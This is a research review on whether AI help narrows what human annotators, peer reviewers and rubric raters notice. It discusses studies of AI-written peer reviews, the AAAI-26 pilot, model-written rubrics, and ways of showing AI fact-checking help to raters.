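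In one pair, the first sentence said a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said inserts can cost as much as $5. Two annotators said the first sentence gave no upper limit, so neither label applied. One annotator labeled the pair a contradiction but later rejected their own explanation, although two of the others found it reasonable. Under the strict rule, the contradiction label counted as an error.

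Annotators stood by 89 percent of their explanations. Removing the errors raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but left an average of 1.5 different labels per pair. Much of the disagreement was therefore real. The study didn't involve a model, but researchers could use the same procedure to study suggestions. They could find the labels that unaided annotators give but that disappear when people see a model's answer, then ask the unaided annotators to judge their explanations for those labels again. This would show whether the suggestion had removed errors, which the annotators would now reject, or valid labels, which they would still accept.

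Outside judges can also help. When the parser study's human-written answers differed from the corrected ones, Berzak and colleagues asked a fifth person, who didn't know where the answers came from, to rank them. If a reviewer had approved a choice that only one parser made, judges preferred the human-written answer in roughly 80 percent of cases where the dispute was about grammatical structure. Most of those approved choices were errors that the parser had introduced. If both parsers made the same choice, the preference shrank to between 52 and 58 percent. Some of those cases may have had two acceptable answers, and others may just have been hard to judge.

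### When nobody can tell

All of these checks need some labels from people who didn't see the suggestion. If everyone saw it, the data don't show how annotators would have read the material without it, and high agreement fits either explanation. The same problem carries over to any model trained on the labels.

Unaided labels may not be enough either. Suppose one of five unaided annotators gives the Phipps quote a label that nobody else chose. She may have clicked the wrong box or noticed something the others missed, and her label alone doesn't show which. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) suggests looking for a pattern across annotators. If a text is ambiguous, other people and other models should disagree about it too. If the codebook is the cause, clarifying it should reduce the disagreement. The New York codebook could be clearer, since its published version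 uses the same sentence, about a church that helped with childcare, to illustrate both "Civic organizations" and fear of the virus.

The 15 extra quotes about basing decisions on data remain unexplained. GPT-4 may have drawn attention to a motive that tired online workers overlooked, or it may have applied the label too freely and led the workers to do the same. The community workers who wrote the codebook had also labeled quotes from these conversations and would be well placed to judge which happened, but the experiment used the online workers' majority as its standard instead.

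## Does AI help widen or narrow what peer reviewers raise?

AI reviews of scientific papers contain valid criticisms that no human reviewer made, so adding one to a set of human reviews gives authors a wider range of criticism. But nobody has shown whether people who read an AI review first raise fewer points of their own. Nearly all the research compares AI reviews with reviews by people who never saw them.

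In peer review, researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Each paper usually gets several reviewers, partly because editors expect them to notice different things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,600 researchers, over half of whom had used AI tools while reviewing, in some cases against the rules.

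### Criticisms that only the AI made

Kim and colleagues collected the official reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They also had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, review the same manuscripts. They split the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms, which 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging. The scientists recorded whether each criticism was correct, significant, and backed by enough evidence.

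About 26 percent of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review of the same paper. The scientists judged 82 percent of these correct, compared with 84 percent of the AI criticisms that human reviewers had also made. The criticisms only the AI made were a little less likely to meet all three standards (48 percent, compared with 55 percent).

Some of these criticisms came from checks that people rarely find time for. GPT-5.2 compared the central formula in one physics paper with the code and found that readers couldn't tell which version the researchers had run. No other reviewer, human or AI, had checked this. The scientist who judged the criticism was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly read code because it takes too long.

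The AI reviews also left out most of what people had raised. On average, one AI review covered 27 percent of a human reviewer's criticisms, and all three combined covered 46 percent. For human criticisms that met all three standards, the figures were 36 and 59 percent. A reviewer who started from one AI review would have to find nearly two-thirds of those criticisms on their own.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared reviews by GPT-5-mini with human reviews of 1,441 papers. The human reviewers wrote more about the novelty of a study's design and the clarity of its presentation, while the model concentrated on empirical rigor and technical implementation. In the comments that Kim and colleagues collected, the scientists' most frequent complaint was that the AI didn't know what was normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper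 for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis, but researchers at CERN keep that information internal and reviewers don't expect them to share it. If reviewers let the AI decide what they look at, novelty and the customs of the field are what they are most likely to overlook.

An AI reviewer and a human may also comment on the same part of a paper but raise different problems. The three AI reviews together commented on the parts of the paper addressed by 83 percent of the human criticisms, but made only 46 percent of those criticisms. Kim and colleagues give the example of two reviewers who both mention Figure 2, one because it lacks error bars and the other because of its color scheme. Someone who has read the comment about error bars might feel that Figure 2 has been dealt with. That is a guess, since the human reviewers in this study hadn't read the AI reviews.

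### How can humans overlap by both 3 and 26 percent?

Kim and colleagues report that AI reviewers overlap with each other by 21 percent, while human reviewers overlap with each other by only 3 percent. But they also found that, in the same human reviews, one reviewer covers 25.8 percent of another's criticisms.

The smaller figure, 3.4 percent before rounding, is the share of matches among all possible pairs of one criticism from each review. Two reviews with nine criticisms each give 81 pairs, so even if both reviewers had made exactly the same nine points, only nine pairs, or 11 percent, would match. The 25.8 percent is the share of one reviewer's criticisms that match at least one of the other's, which would be 100 percent for those two reviews.

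If each pair has a chance *p* of matching, and the second reviewer made *n* criticisms, the chance that a given criticism has at least one match is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms, so with *p* at 0.034, the formula gives 26 percent. The answer is this close partly by luck, because real reviews vary in length and the formula treats matches as independent, but the two figures don't conflict.

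The same arithmetic makes the AI reviewers look more alike than they are, because shorter reviews get a higher score for the same degree of agreement. The instructions limited each AI review to five criticisms, and the average was 4.2. If two identical reviews had four criticisms each, 25 percent of the pairs of criticisms would match, compared with 11 percent if they had nine each. The AI models also had to choose the most significant problems, which are probably the ones that reviewers agree on most. The human reviewers might have overlapped more too if they had been limited to five criticisms each.

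The human figure is also quite uncertain. There were 65,704 pairs, too many for people to compare, so Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge. In a test on 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 wrongly called about 3 percent of the different pairs similar, an error rate nearly as large as the human overlap it was measuring. Correcting for the judge's errors lowered the human overlap from 6.0 percent to 3.4 percent, with a margin of error from 0 to 7.7 percent, and hardly changed the AI figure. The correction relied on a test that contained no pairs of human criticisms.

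### Three humans, three AIs or a mixture

A better way to compare the groups is to ask how many criticisms only one member made. Kim and colleagues put together panels from the existing reviews of 53 papers and counted:

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Made by only one reviewer | Made by only one reviewer and meeting all three standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| 2 humans, 1 AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
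| 1 human, 2 AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

In the human panel, 45 percent of criticisms came from only one reviewer, compared with 24 percent in the AI panel. The AI reviews were still more alike, but the gap is about twofold, smaller than the sixfold gap between 21 and 3 percent.

The third column leaves out every point that two reviewers share, whereas pooled coverage would count each one once. Counted that way, the three AIs raised roughly 6 to 8 different points per paper and the three humans 16 to 19, depending on whether two or three reviewers made each shared point. These totals include mistaken and trivial points, and the AIs' limit of five explains much of the difference. For GPT-5.4, a newer model, raising the limit from five to fifteen increased the share of good human criticisms it covered from 27 to 42 percent, and its own criticisms stayed just as accurate.

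Two humans and one AI did as well as three humans on good points that only one reviewer raised. They also made fewer criticisms that failed at least one of the standards (11.5 per paper, compared with 14.6). Kim and colleagues recommend this mix for conferences that want to reduce reviewers' workload.

However, the people in these mixed panels hadn't seen the AI's review, and the calculation assumes they would have written the same reviews if they had. The two panels tie at 3.9, so if reading the AI's review led the two people to raise even slightly fewer good points of their own, the mixed panel would fall behind the human one on this measure, although it would still save work.

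AI can also narrow the criticism authors receive without changing what reviewers notice. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 screen the criticisms and remove those it rated substandard. For the human panel, this cut the number of good points raised by only one reviewer from 3.9 to 1.9 per paper. Such a filter would spare authors many poor comments, but it would also remove about half of the points that make a third reviewer worth having.

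### How many planted errors do AI reviewers catch?

How many errors a human reviewer would have to find unaided depends heavily on the AI system. The systems in Litvak's test caught 30 to 71 percent of errors, and other tests found lower rates. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference. With ordinary instructions, two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, caught 12 percent of the errors and none of the cases where the text reversed the direction of a trend. A short instruction to check claims against the results and figures raised the overall rate to 22 percent.

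Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, planted 783 errors, one at a time, in papers from the AAAI conference. A model with a single prompt caught 43 percent. A system that examined each paper in several stages and then criticized its own draft caught 64 percent. It did best on technical correctness, at 76 percent, and worst on the significance of the work, at 45 percent. The stage that examined significance caught 53 percent of those errors, but the system left some of them out of the final review.

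These tests used different errors and papers, so their results can't be used to rank the systems. But they show that an AI review can list one in eight flaws or most of them. In the earlier example with 20 flaws, the group lost coverage with the first kind of review and gained it with the second.

Using several systems helps because they don't all catch the same errors, and Litvak calls this a big lever for finding problems. Together the systems caught 93 of 100 errors, but they tend to miss the same ones more than that total suggests. If they had missed errors independently, fewer than one in 100 would have escaped them all, even if ten systems had been as poor as the worst and only one as good as the best. All seven errors that did escape were omissions, so a human reviewer's attention may be most valuable for noticing what is missing.

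The catch rates may also overstate how well the systems find mistakes. In *Beyond Imitation*, every system did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms, so a system could have scored high partly by raising many complaints.

### Better reviews and more varied reviews

Studies disagree on whether AI reviews are better than human ones. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 drafts that university faculty had sent to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts for detailed comments. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews, and former editors of major journals judged a sample without knowing which was which.

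The AI reviews scored higher than the human reviews on every criterion, by wide margins. They made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. AI judges can favor text written by other AI models, so King and Worthington used a judge from a different company and tested for this bias by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. The human reviews also set a high standard, because most authors who answered a survey had rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

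In the *Postgraduate Medical Journal*, Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared ChatGPT's reviews of 119 *BMJ Open* articles with the human reviewers' reports. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reports raised more detailed and more varied points. Rajakumar and colleagues concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgment. But King and Worthington also cite a comparison by Zancanaro and colleagues, in which two editors at a cardiology journal preferred the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

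The results probably differ partly because King and Worthington used a newer model. Their result is a good reason not to assume that AI reviews are still shallow. But they asked which of two reviews was better, whereas Rajakumar and colleagues looked at how varied the points were. An AI could write the best single review of every paper and still add little as the second or third reviewer if it kept making the same kinds of points.

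King and Worthington's data can't show whether AI widens or narrows what peer reviewers raise. Only ten of the drafts had two human reviews, and the AI wrote one review per draft under each of two sets of instructions. King and Worthington say they did not measure the collective consequences of switching to AI reviewing.

If AI reviews really are this good, their effect on human reviewers matters more. A reviewer who has learned that the AI usually writes a better review than she does has good reason to trust it and less reason to look for what it missed.

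### Comments on the review instead of the paper

The largest randomized experiment on AI and human reviewers covered more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR in 2025. Thakkar and colleagues reported the results in *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026). The AI read reviews that people had already submitted, flagged vague or unprofessional comments and suggested improvements. It made suggestions on 43 percent of the reviews.

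According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, 27 percent of reviewers updated their reviews. The reviews became about 80 words longer, and judges found them more informative. Reviewers were also more active in the later exchange with the authors.

This shows that AI can get reviewers to do more work, which matters at a conference of that size. It is much weaker evidence about the range of flaws they notice. Suppose a reviewer writes that "the experiments are weak", the AI asks her to be specific, and she adds two sentences about a missing comparison. The comment is now more useful to the authors, but she may have had that comparison in mind all along. Eighty extra words could describe a new flaw or explain an old one more clearly, and we can't tell which from length or informativeness.

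The AI gave feedback only on finished reviews, so the feedback couldn't have influenced how reviewers first read the paper. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if reviewers started with an AI review.

Zhu and colleagues cite an estimate that ICLR reviewers chose to use AI assistance in at least 15.8 percent of reviews. These reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than other reviews of the same papers, so the difference can't be due to AI users getting better papers. But reviewers who choose to use AI may already be more generous or more hurried, and scores don't show which flaws they noticed.

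### Who saw the AI reviews at AAAI-26?

AAAI, another large AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting by giving one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. These reviews were clearly labeled, included no score or recommendation, and cost less than a dollar each. They didn't replace any human reviewers, and each paper also had at least two human reviews in the first phase.

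People saw the AI review at different times, as far as the account by Biswas and colleagues allows one to reconstruct:

| Who | When they saw the AI review | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Senior committee members and area chairs | With the human reviews, during phase 1 | Decide which papers moved on to phase 2 |
| Reviewers of papers rejected in phase 1 | When the decisions came out | Nothing for that paper |
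| Reviewers of papers in phase 2 | At the start of the authors' reply period | Discuss the paper and reconsider |
| Authors | When the decision came out or the reply period began | Reply, if the paper was in phase 2 |

Ordinary reviewers apparently wrote their own reviews before seeing the AI's. The senior people saw both kinds together before making their first decision, so if the AI review steered anyone's attention early on, it was probably theirs.

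In the best-known result of the pilot's survey, only 13.8 percent of committee members who responded agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6 percent disagreed. This is weak evidence that AI reviews have little influence, because about nine in ten of the committee's responses on AI reviews came from ordinary reviewers, who had already formed an opinion. Some of them were reviewing papers that the conference had already rejected. The figure mostly measures how often an AI review changes someone's mind late in the process, and people aren't always aware of what influenced them.

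Most of the survey's 5,834 responses were about human reviews. The AI reviews drew 2,009 responses, 575 of them from authors. Taking part was voluntary, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

Respondents thought the AI and human reviews complemented each other. Among committee members, 47 percent agreed that the AI had found something a human would have had difficulty catching, and 21 percent disagreed. But 49 percent agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. They could see those omissions partly because they had already read the paper. Someone who started with the AI review would have had no points of their own to compare it with.

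Authors were less sure that the AI added much. About 34 percent agreed that it raised important points missing from the human reviews, while 38 percent disagreed. In written comments, respondents complained most often that the AI was weak at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact. They also mentioned nitpicking and excessive length. A long list of small points would use up a reviewer's time if she had to check it before starting her own reading.

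The pilot can't measure whether AI reviews made the human reviews narrower, because every paper got an AI review. To find out, the organizers would have needed to withhold the AI review from a random share of papers and compare what people wrote. With almost 23,000 papers, even a small share would have made a very large experiment.

### Four people and one critique

A small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) is closer to this report's question. Four researchers judged a paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025. They all received the same detailed ChatGPT critique, which listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score, instead of reviewing the paper from scratch. They could also look at the paper, and two did. This was half of a larger design in which people and AI check each other's reviews.

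The reviewers who had the critique gave the paper scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The four original reviewers, who did not have it, had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. On ICLR's scale, 5 means just below the bar for acceptance and 6 just above, so the new scores were as close to the borderline as possible. Wang and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the critique may have anchored the scores there.

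Chance could also explain the result. Suppose the critique had no effect and the same eight scores were randomly assigned to two groups of four. The first group would get only fives and sixes in 15 of the 70 possible assignments, or about 21 percent of the time. A result that chance would produce about one time in five is weak evidence, even before considering how Wang and colleagues chose the paper.

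The paper under review was chosen because its original reviewers had disagreed so much. Most papers don't get both a 3 and an 8, so four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less than the first four even without AI help. The original scores also came after the authors had replied to the reviews, while the new group saw no reply. And the new group had been recruited for a study, whereas the original reviewers were helping to make a real decision.

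Because the study used only one paper, it can't separate the effect of AI help from the effect of this particular critique. A critique with one devastating objection might have produced four scores of 3. A study of thirty papers, each with a group that saw the critique and a group that didn't, would be far more informative than adding thirty people to this study.

Even a solid result on scores would not show which flaws people noticed. Four reviewers could all give a 5 for different reasons, agreeing on the verdict without covering fewer flaws between them. But in this study two of the four never opened the paper, so they had almost no chance of finding a flaw that the critique didn't name. All four said the task was easier than an ordinary review. Three thought the quality of their output improved. The fourth, who had consulted the paper, thought it got worse and worried that the critique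 might be biased.

### A trial that is still to come

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned reviewers to read an AI review before writing their own. The closest is a pilot planned in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), with 50 students from one laboratory. Each student will write a review alone and lock it in. Some will then receive AI feedback, while the others keep working without help for the same amount of time.

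That second group is an improvement because, if the students with AI feedback find more flaws, the extra time can't be the reason. The locked reviews will also show what each student had noticed before the AI feedback arrived, so the researchers could separate points a student copied from points she added herself.

Because every student first reads the paper alone, the pilot can't show whether an AI review would narrow that first reading. Testing this would require a third group that gets the AI feedback at the start and has the same total time as the others. Researchers could then compare how many valid points each group raises that the AI didn't mention.

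## What do model-written rubrics leave out, and do people fill the gaps?

On difficult tasks, model-written rubrics leave out about half to three-quarters of the criteria that experts include. They are weakest at covering whether an answer should have questioned the request. Raters could catch flaws that a rubric doesn't cover, but there is very little evidence on whether they do. No published experiment appears to have compared the number of flaws noticed by raters given a model-written rubric, raters given an expert's rubric and raters given none.

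### From a question to a score

Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, told a model to act as a physician who writes rubrics for AI health assistants. The prompt included a patient's conversation but no answer to it. The model had to list what a good answer should do and what mistakes it must avoid. It also had to give each item a whole number of points, positive for good behavior and negative for mistakes, and more important items counted for more. A judge then decided whether each item described the answer. As in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the score was the share of the available points that the answer earned, but here mistakes subtracted points.

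Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, use the same formula and raise any negative result to zero.

In an invented case, a 67-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to do about a knee that has hurt since she spent the weekend gardening. A model writes five criteria, and a judge applies them to two answers:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
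| Recommends rest and a gradual return to activity | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Names a painkiller and its maximum dose | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists warning signs that need a doctor | +7 | Yes | No |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| States a firm diagnosis without an examination | −6 | No | No |
| Score | | 18/18 = 1.00 | 11/18 = 0.61 |

Answer A recommends ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding in someone who takes warfarin. Answer B warns her about this risk and suggests paracetamol instead. None of the five criteria mentions warfarin, so the scores reflect neither A's worst flaw nor B's warning.

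Adding a sixth criterion that deducts 10 points for recommending ibuprofen to someone on warfarin would cut A's score to 0.44, below B's 0.61. With a 5-point deduction, A would still win with 0.72, so a rubric can cover a flaw but give it too little weight.

A rater who knows about warfarin might well notice the danger while using this list. But if the form has no field for other problems, she can only give A full marks or interpret a criterion loosely, for example by deciding that ibuprofen doesn't count as a painkiller for this patient. Yang and colleagues list similar "halo effects" among the weaknesses of rubrics, where a rater's overall impression influences her scores on individual criteria. Here the halo effect would help by taking 4 points off A, but A would still beat B by 0.78 to 0.61.

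### What experts include and models don't

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the gap with 1,147 pairs of AI answers, treating people's recorded preferences as correct. They chose hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. For each request, two experts separately wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged their lists, keeping only what both supported. Most of the final lists had four to six items.

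Models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the experts' rubric. These are the percentages they got right for four of the seven models:

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

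Across all seven judge models, the experts' rubrics beat the models' own by 22 to 28 points. The gap was only slightly smaller for the strongest judge than for the weakest, though newer models probably write better rubrics than these did.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the lists themselves and found that five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26 and 54 percent of the experts' criteria. Three kinds of criteria stand out among the missing ones.

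- **Feasibility.** A user wanted Java code to convert every possible database query from one system to another, which is unrealistic. The experts' list required an answer to admit this and say which queries it would handle. The model's list required particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned, and it favored an answer that claimed to handle everything.
- **Missing facts.** Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The experts wanted the answer to ask for the rate. The model's list checked the arithmetic, so an answer that simply assumed 3 percent came out ahead.
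- **Refusal.** For harmful requests, the experts' criteria required a refusal. A model's list for one such request had an item for each detail the user wanted. On safety pairs, judges with model-written rubrics were right only 25 to 39 percent of the time, compared with 89 to 95 percent with the experts' rubrics.

In all three cases, the model's criteria covered how well an answer carried out the request, but not whether it should have. Leaving the winter figures out of the bus report is a related flaw.

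Some of these numbers exaggerate the problem. Zhang and colleagues report a "hallucination rate" of between 54 and 76 percent, which is the share of model-written criteria that matched nothing on the experts' lists. One method wrote about 15 criteria per task. Even if five had matched five expert criteria, the other ten would have counted as hallucinations, a rate of 67 percent. The method's actual rate was 73 percent. The experts' lists also left out anything that only one of the two experts had supported, so a model could lose credit for a point that a good expert had made.

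The matching was also strict, counting a criterion only if it would accept and reject practically the same answers as the expert's version. That makes sense for a model judge, but a person may need only a hint. "States its assumptions" wouldn't match "asks for the missing interest rate", yet it could easily lead a rater to notice that the prompt never gave the 3 percent rate used in the answer.

Poor criteria can also be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which simple model-written rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on the JudgeBench benchmark from 55.6 to 42.9 percent. *When Rubrics Backfire*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that natural-looking changes to a rubric's wording can shift a model judge's preferences without showing up in its overall benchmark results.

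These results are about rubric quality and the accuracy of model judges. They show how much a human rater would have to add, but not whether she would add it.

### Why reviewing the list may not reveal the gaps

Developers often ask experts to check a model's draft rubric before raters use it. This should catch some omissions, but a rubric can lack something essential even when every item on it looks fine.

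In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) used 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models, to identify nine types of rubric failure, a list they call RIFT. The types include vague language, duplicate criteria, needlessly rigid requirements, criteria that an answer can satisfy by padding, and weights that let minor points make up for a major failure. Another type, "missing criteria", means that the request contains a checkable requirement that no criterion covers. In one example, the user wants a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone, grammar and spelling.

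RIFT names the failures but doesn't show how much more often models make them than people do. A later experiment by Aich and colleagues helps explain why omissions are hard to catch. They deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics, in one version by deleting half the criteria. Five experts simulated by GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remaining criterion was essential. Their average judgment hardly changed, because deleting one criterion doesn't make the others less sensible. The damaged rubrics were shorter, but someone reviewing a model's draft has no complete version to compare it with.

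Aich and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 both the damaged rubrics and the intact ones. It named the right fault, or correctly reported none, 57 percent of the time, but it recognized only 18 percent of the intact rubrics as having no fault. So asking another model whether a rubric is missing anything may produce many reports of faults without giving a reliable answer.

Experts' rubrics aren't perfect either. *Rubricon* reviewed the expert-written rubrics in many datasets and excluded many of them. Aich and colleagues report that 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. However, a model simulating experts decided which criteria were essential, and it may have been wrong in some of those ten cases.

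The gaps may also depend on which model writes the rubric. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had models design their own criteria, a method they call GER-Eval. The models wrote clear criteria suited to each task and applied them fairly consistently, but scored less reliably when a task depended on facts and knowledge. Each model was consistent in how it evaluated, but approaches differed between models. This is inconvenient for developers who want comparable scores, but it could improve pooled coverage, because raters given rubrics from different models might not all lack the same criteria.

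### Raters with a list in front of them

The closest thing to a test with people is a small experiment in an appendix to *RubricBench*. Two experienced annotators chose the better answer in 100 of the pairs, using rubrics written by experts in one condition and by Gemini in the other. Gemini also judged the pairs under both conditions.

| Judge | Experts' rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% correct | 61% correct |
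| Gemini | 83% correct | 54% correct |

People's lead over Gemini was 7 points with Gemini's rubrics and 9 points with the experts'. If people had used their own knowledge to fill the gaps in Gemini's weaker rubrics, their lead should have been larger with those rubrics. By this rough measure, they didn't fill the gaps, but with only 100 pairs, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

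Zhang and colleagues conclude that even people struggle when a poor rubric constrains them. The result fits that, but the annotators' job was to judge under the rubric, so their choices don't show what they noticed. One of them might have seen that an answer's interest rate was made up and still chosen that answer because it met more of the criteria.

The study also had no condition without a rubric, so it can't show whether Gemini's lists helped or hurt. The correct answers were themselves people's preferences, which suggests that unaided people would often get them right. If they would have scored 80 percent, Gemini's lists made people much less accurate. But Zhang and colleagues had picked pairs that mislead hasty judges, so two people working quickly without criteria might have done no better than 61 percent.

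Yang and colleagues had 51 lawyers score some pieces of legal work against a rubric and, for other tasks, pick the better of two pieces without set criteria, though legal experts wrote the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the work, following instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate on qualities such as analytical depth, nuance and willingness to take a position.

When the lawyers chose freely, they preferred the piece meant to be better 67 percent of the time. With rubrics, that piece scored higher 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half, and each evaluation took more than twice as long. The difference grew when the judgments on each task were pooled, with rankings from free choices having an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for rankings from rubrics. When two pieces of different quality were scored on the same criterion, they got the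 same points about three-quarters of the time.

The rubrics may have lacked items for depth and nuance, leaving lawyers who noticed those qualities no way to give credit for them. But comparing two pieces is also easier than scoring one at a time, and the better pieces tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues reversed which piece was longer in 300 comparisons and estimated that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. Longer legal work may be more thorough, so that part of the advantage isn't necessarily a mistake. Still, the experiment is better evidence about what rubric scores measure than about what lawyers notice.

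### Criteria that appear during the grading

A rubric written in advance assumes that someone can say what matters before seeing the answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine software practitioners try to do this. The practitioners checked how well a model had picked out well-known people and organizations mentioned in 100 tweets. They used a tool in which GPT-4 suggested criteria, and they gave a sample of the model's answers a thumbs up or down.

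Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Another had to rethink how to treat hashtags after seeing that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and compare it to teachers updating a marking scheme as they see which errors students make.

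If raters discover criteria by reading the work, a fixed list could stop them. The tool didn't let participants add criteria while grading. One participant who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria found rules that weren't in the original instructions. Another, who chose criteria before grading any outputs, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

But four of the five participants in the study who wanted new criteria had started from GPT-4's list and found its gaps anyway. The fifth was one of only two participants who graded before seeing the list. The participants were building their own checks, however, and could reject any of GPT-4's suggestions. A paid rater who has to fill in someone else's form has less reason to ask whether it is complete.

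People don't always change a criterion because they have learned something. The participant who moved from "all proper nouns" to "most" may have understood the task better, or she may have got used to the model's mistakes. A fixed criterion at least keeps standards from slipping during a session.

### Inspectors, teachers and the case for a list

Experiments on software inspection test more directly whether looking for some faults makes people miss others. Porter, Votta and Basili found that giving reviewers specific procedures didn't make them miss other faults, and that an ordinary checklist didn't help. Other research groups repeated the experiments and got consistent results.

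A typical rubric is more like a checklist because it doesn't tell the rater how to look for problems. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta argue that checklists leave reviewers to search unsystematically, as does reading without any method. For the patient with the sore knee, a checklist item might be "The advice is safe". A procedure would be to list every medicine the patient mentions and check each one for interactions with every medicine the answer recommends. That would catch the warfarin problem and interactions that the rubric's author had never heard of.

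The results from the inspectors are only partly reassuring, because inspectors had to report any fault they found, whereas a rater with a rubric has to say whether each criterion is met. The checklist and no-method groups found the same total number of faults, but the checklist could still have shifted reviewers' attention, so that they found more of the listed faults and fewer of the others.

In education, doubts about preset criteria have mostly taken the form of arguments. Yang and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Sadler, among other sources, for their warning about unforeseen qualities. An essay might satisfy every item in the marking scheme and still be dull, or fail several and be the best in the class. Most teachers will recognize the problem, but we can't tell from it whether the marker overlooked the essay's strengths or noticed them and had no criterion to credit them under.

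Unaided people skip things too, which is the case for giving raters criteria. Three of Shankar's nine participants found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind while grading and wanted the tool to prompt them for each one. Eight were pleased that GPT-4's suggestions reflected what they wanted, and one said the list cured her writer's block. A rater who has read thirty medical answers may well stop looking for warning signs unless an item reminds her. But if the boxes are already ticked, she may just accept them, as annotators usually do with suggested labels.

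Criteria can also direct raters' attention to what an answer leaves out. A rater who sees a neat calculation at 3 percent has no reason to think about the interest rate, but a rubric item about missing information makes her look for what's missing. The experts in *RubricBench* wrote such items without seeing any answers. A good rubric could therefore help raters notice omissions like those every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's test, if its author thinks of them.

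So even a small contribution from an expert is valuable. Of the five generation methods that Zhang and colleagues compared, the one that recovered the most expert criteria started from broad criteria that people had chosen. Generating more model-written rubrics for the same task barely helped, and neither did having the model revise its list. But with two of the experts' criteria, picked at random, Gemini 3 Flash judged 75 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with about 58 percent using its own full list. If human raters respond in a similar way, an expert with only ten minutes might help more by writing two criteria before seeing the model's draft than by editing the fifteen in it.

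## Which ways of showing AI help keep raters looking for themselves?

How much raters check for themselves depends on what the help contains and when they see it. In the most thorough comparison, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran ten versions of the same fact-checking task. Raters accepted the AI's mistakes when they saw its verdict together with its reasons or confidence. They did best when they saw only the evidence the AI had collected.

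### Nine ways to help a fact-checker

Online workers read a reply from Google's chatbot and judged whether one sentence in it was accurate. A typical sentence, from a reply explaining why some lakes are green, was "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The set had 1,918 sentences from replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had already labeled each sentence, and the majority's answer counted as correct.

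The assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether each claim held up and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on every sentence and used the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

The AI's output came in separate parts, so different groups of raters could see different parts. One group saw only the search results. Another also saw the quotations the AI had selected. Other groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. In the "debate" version, raters saw two full write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. About 70 people took part in each version, and nobody took part in more than one.

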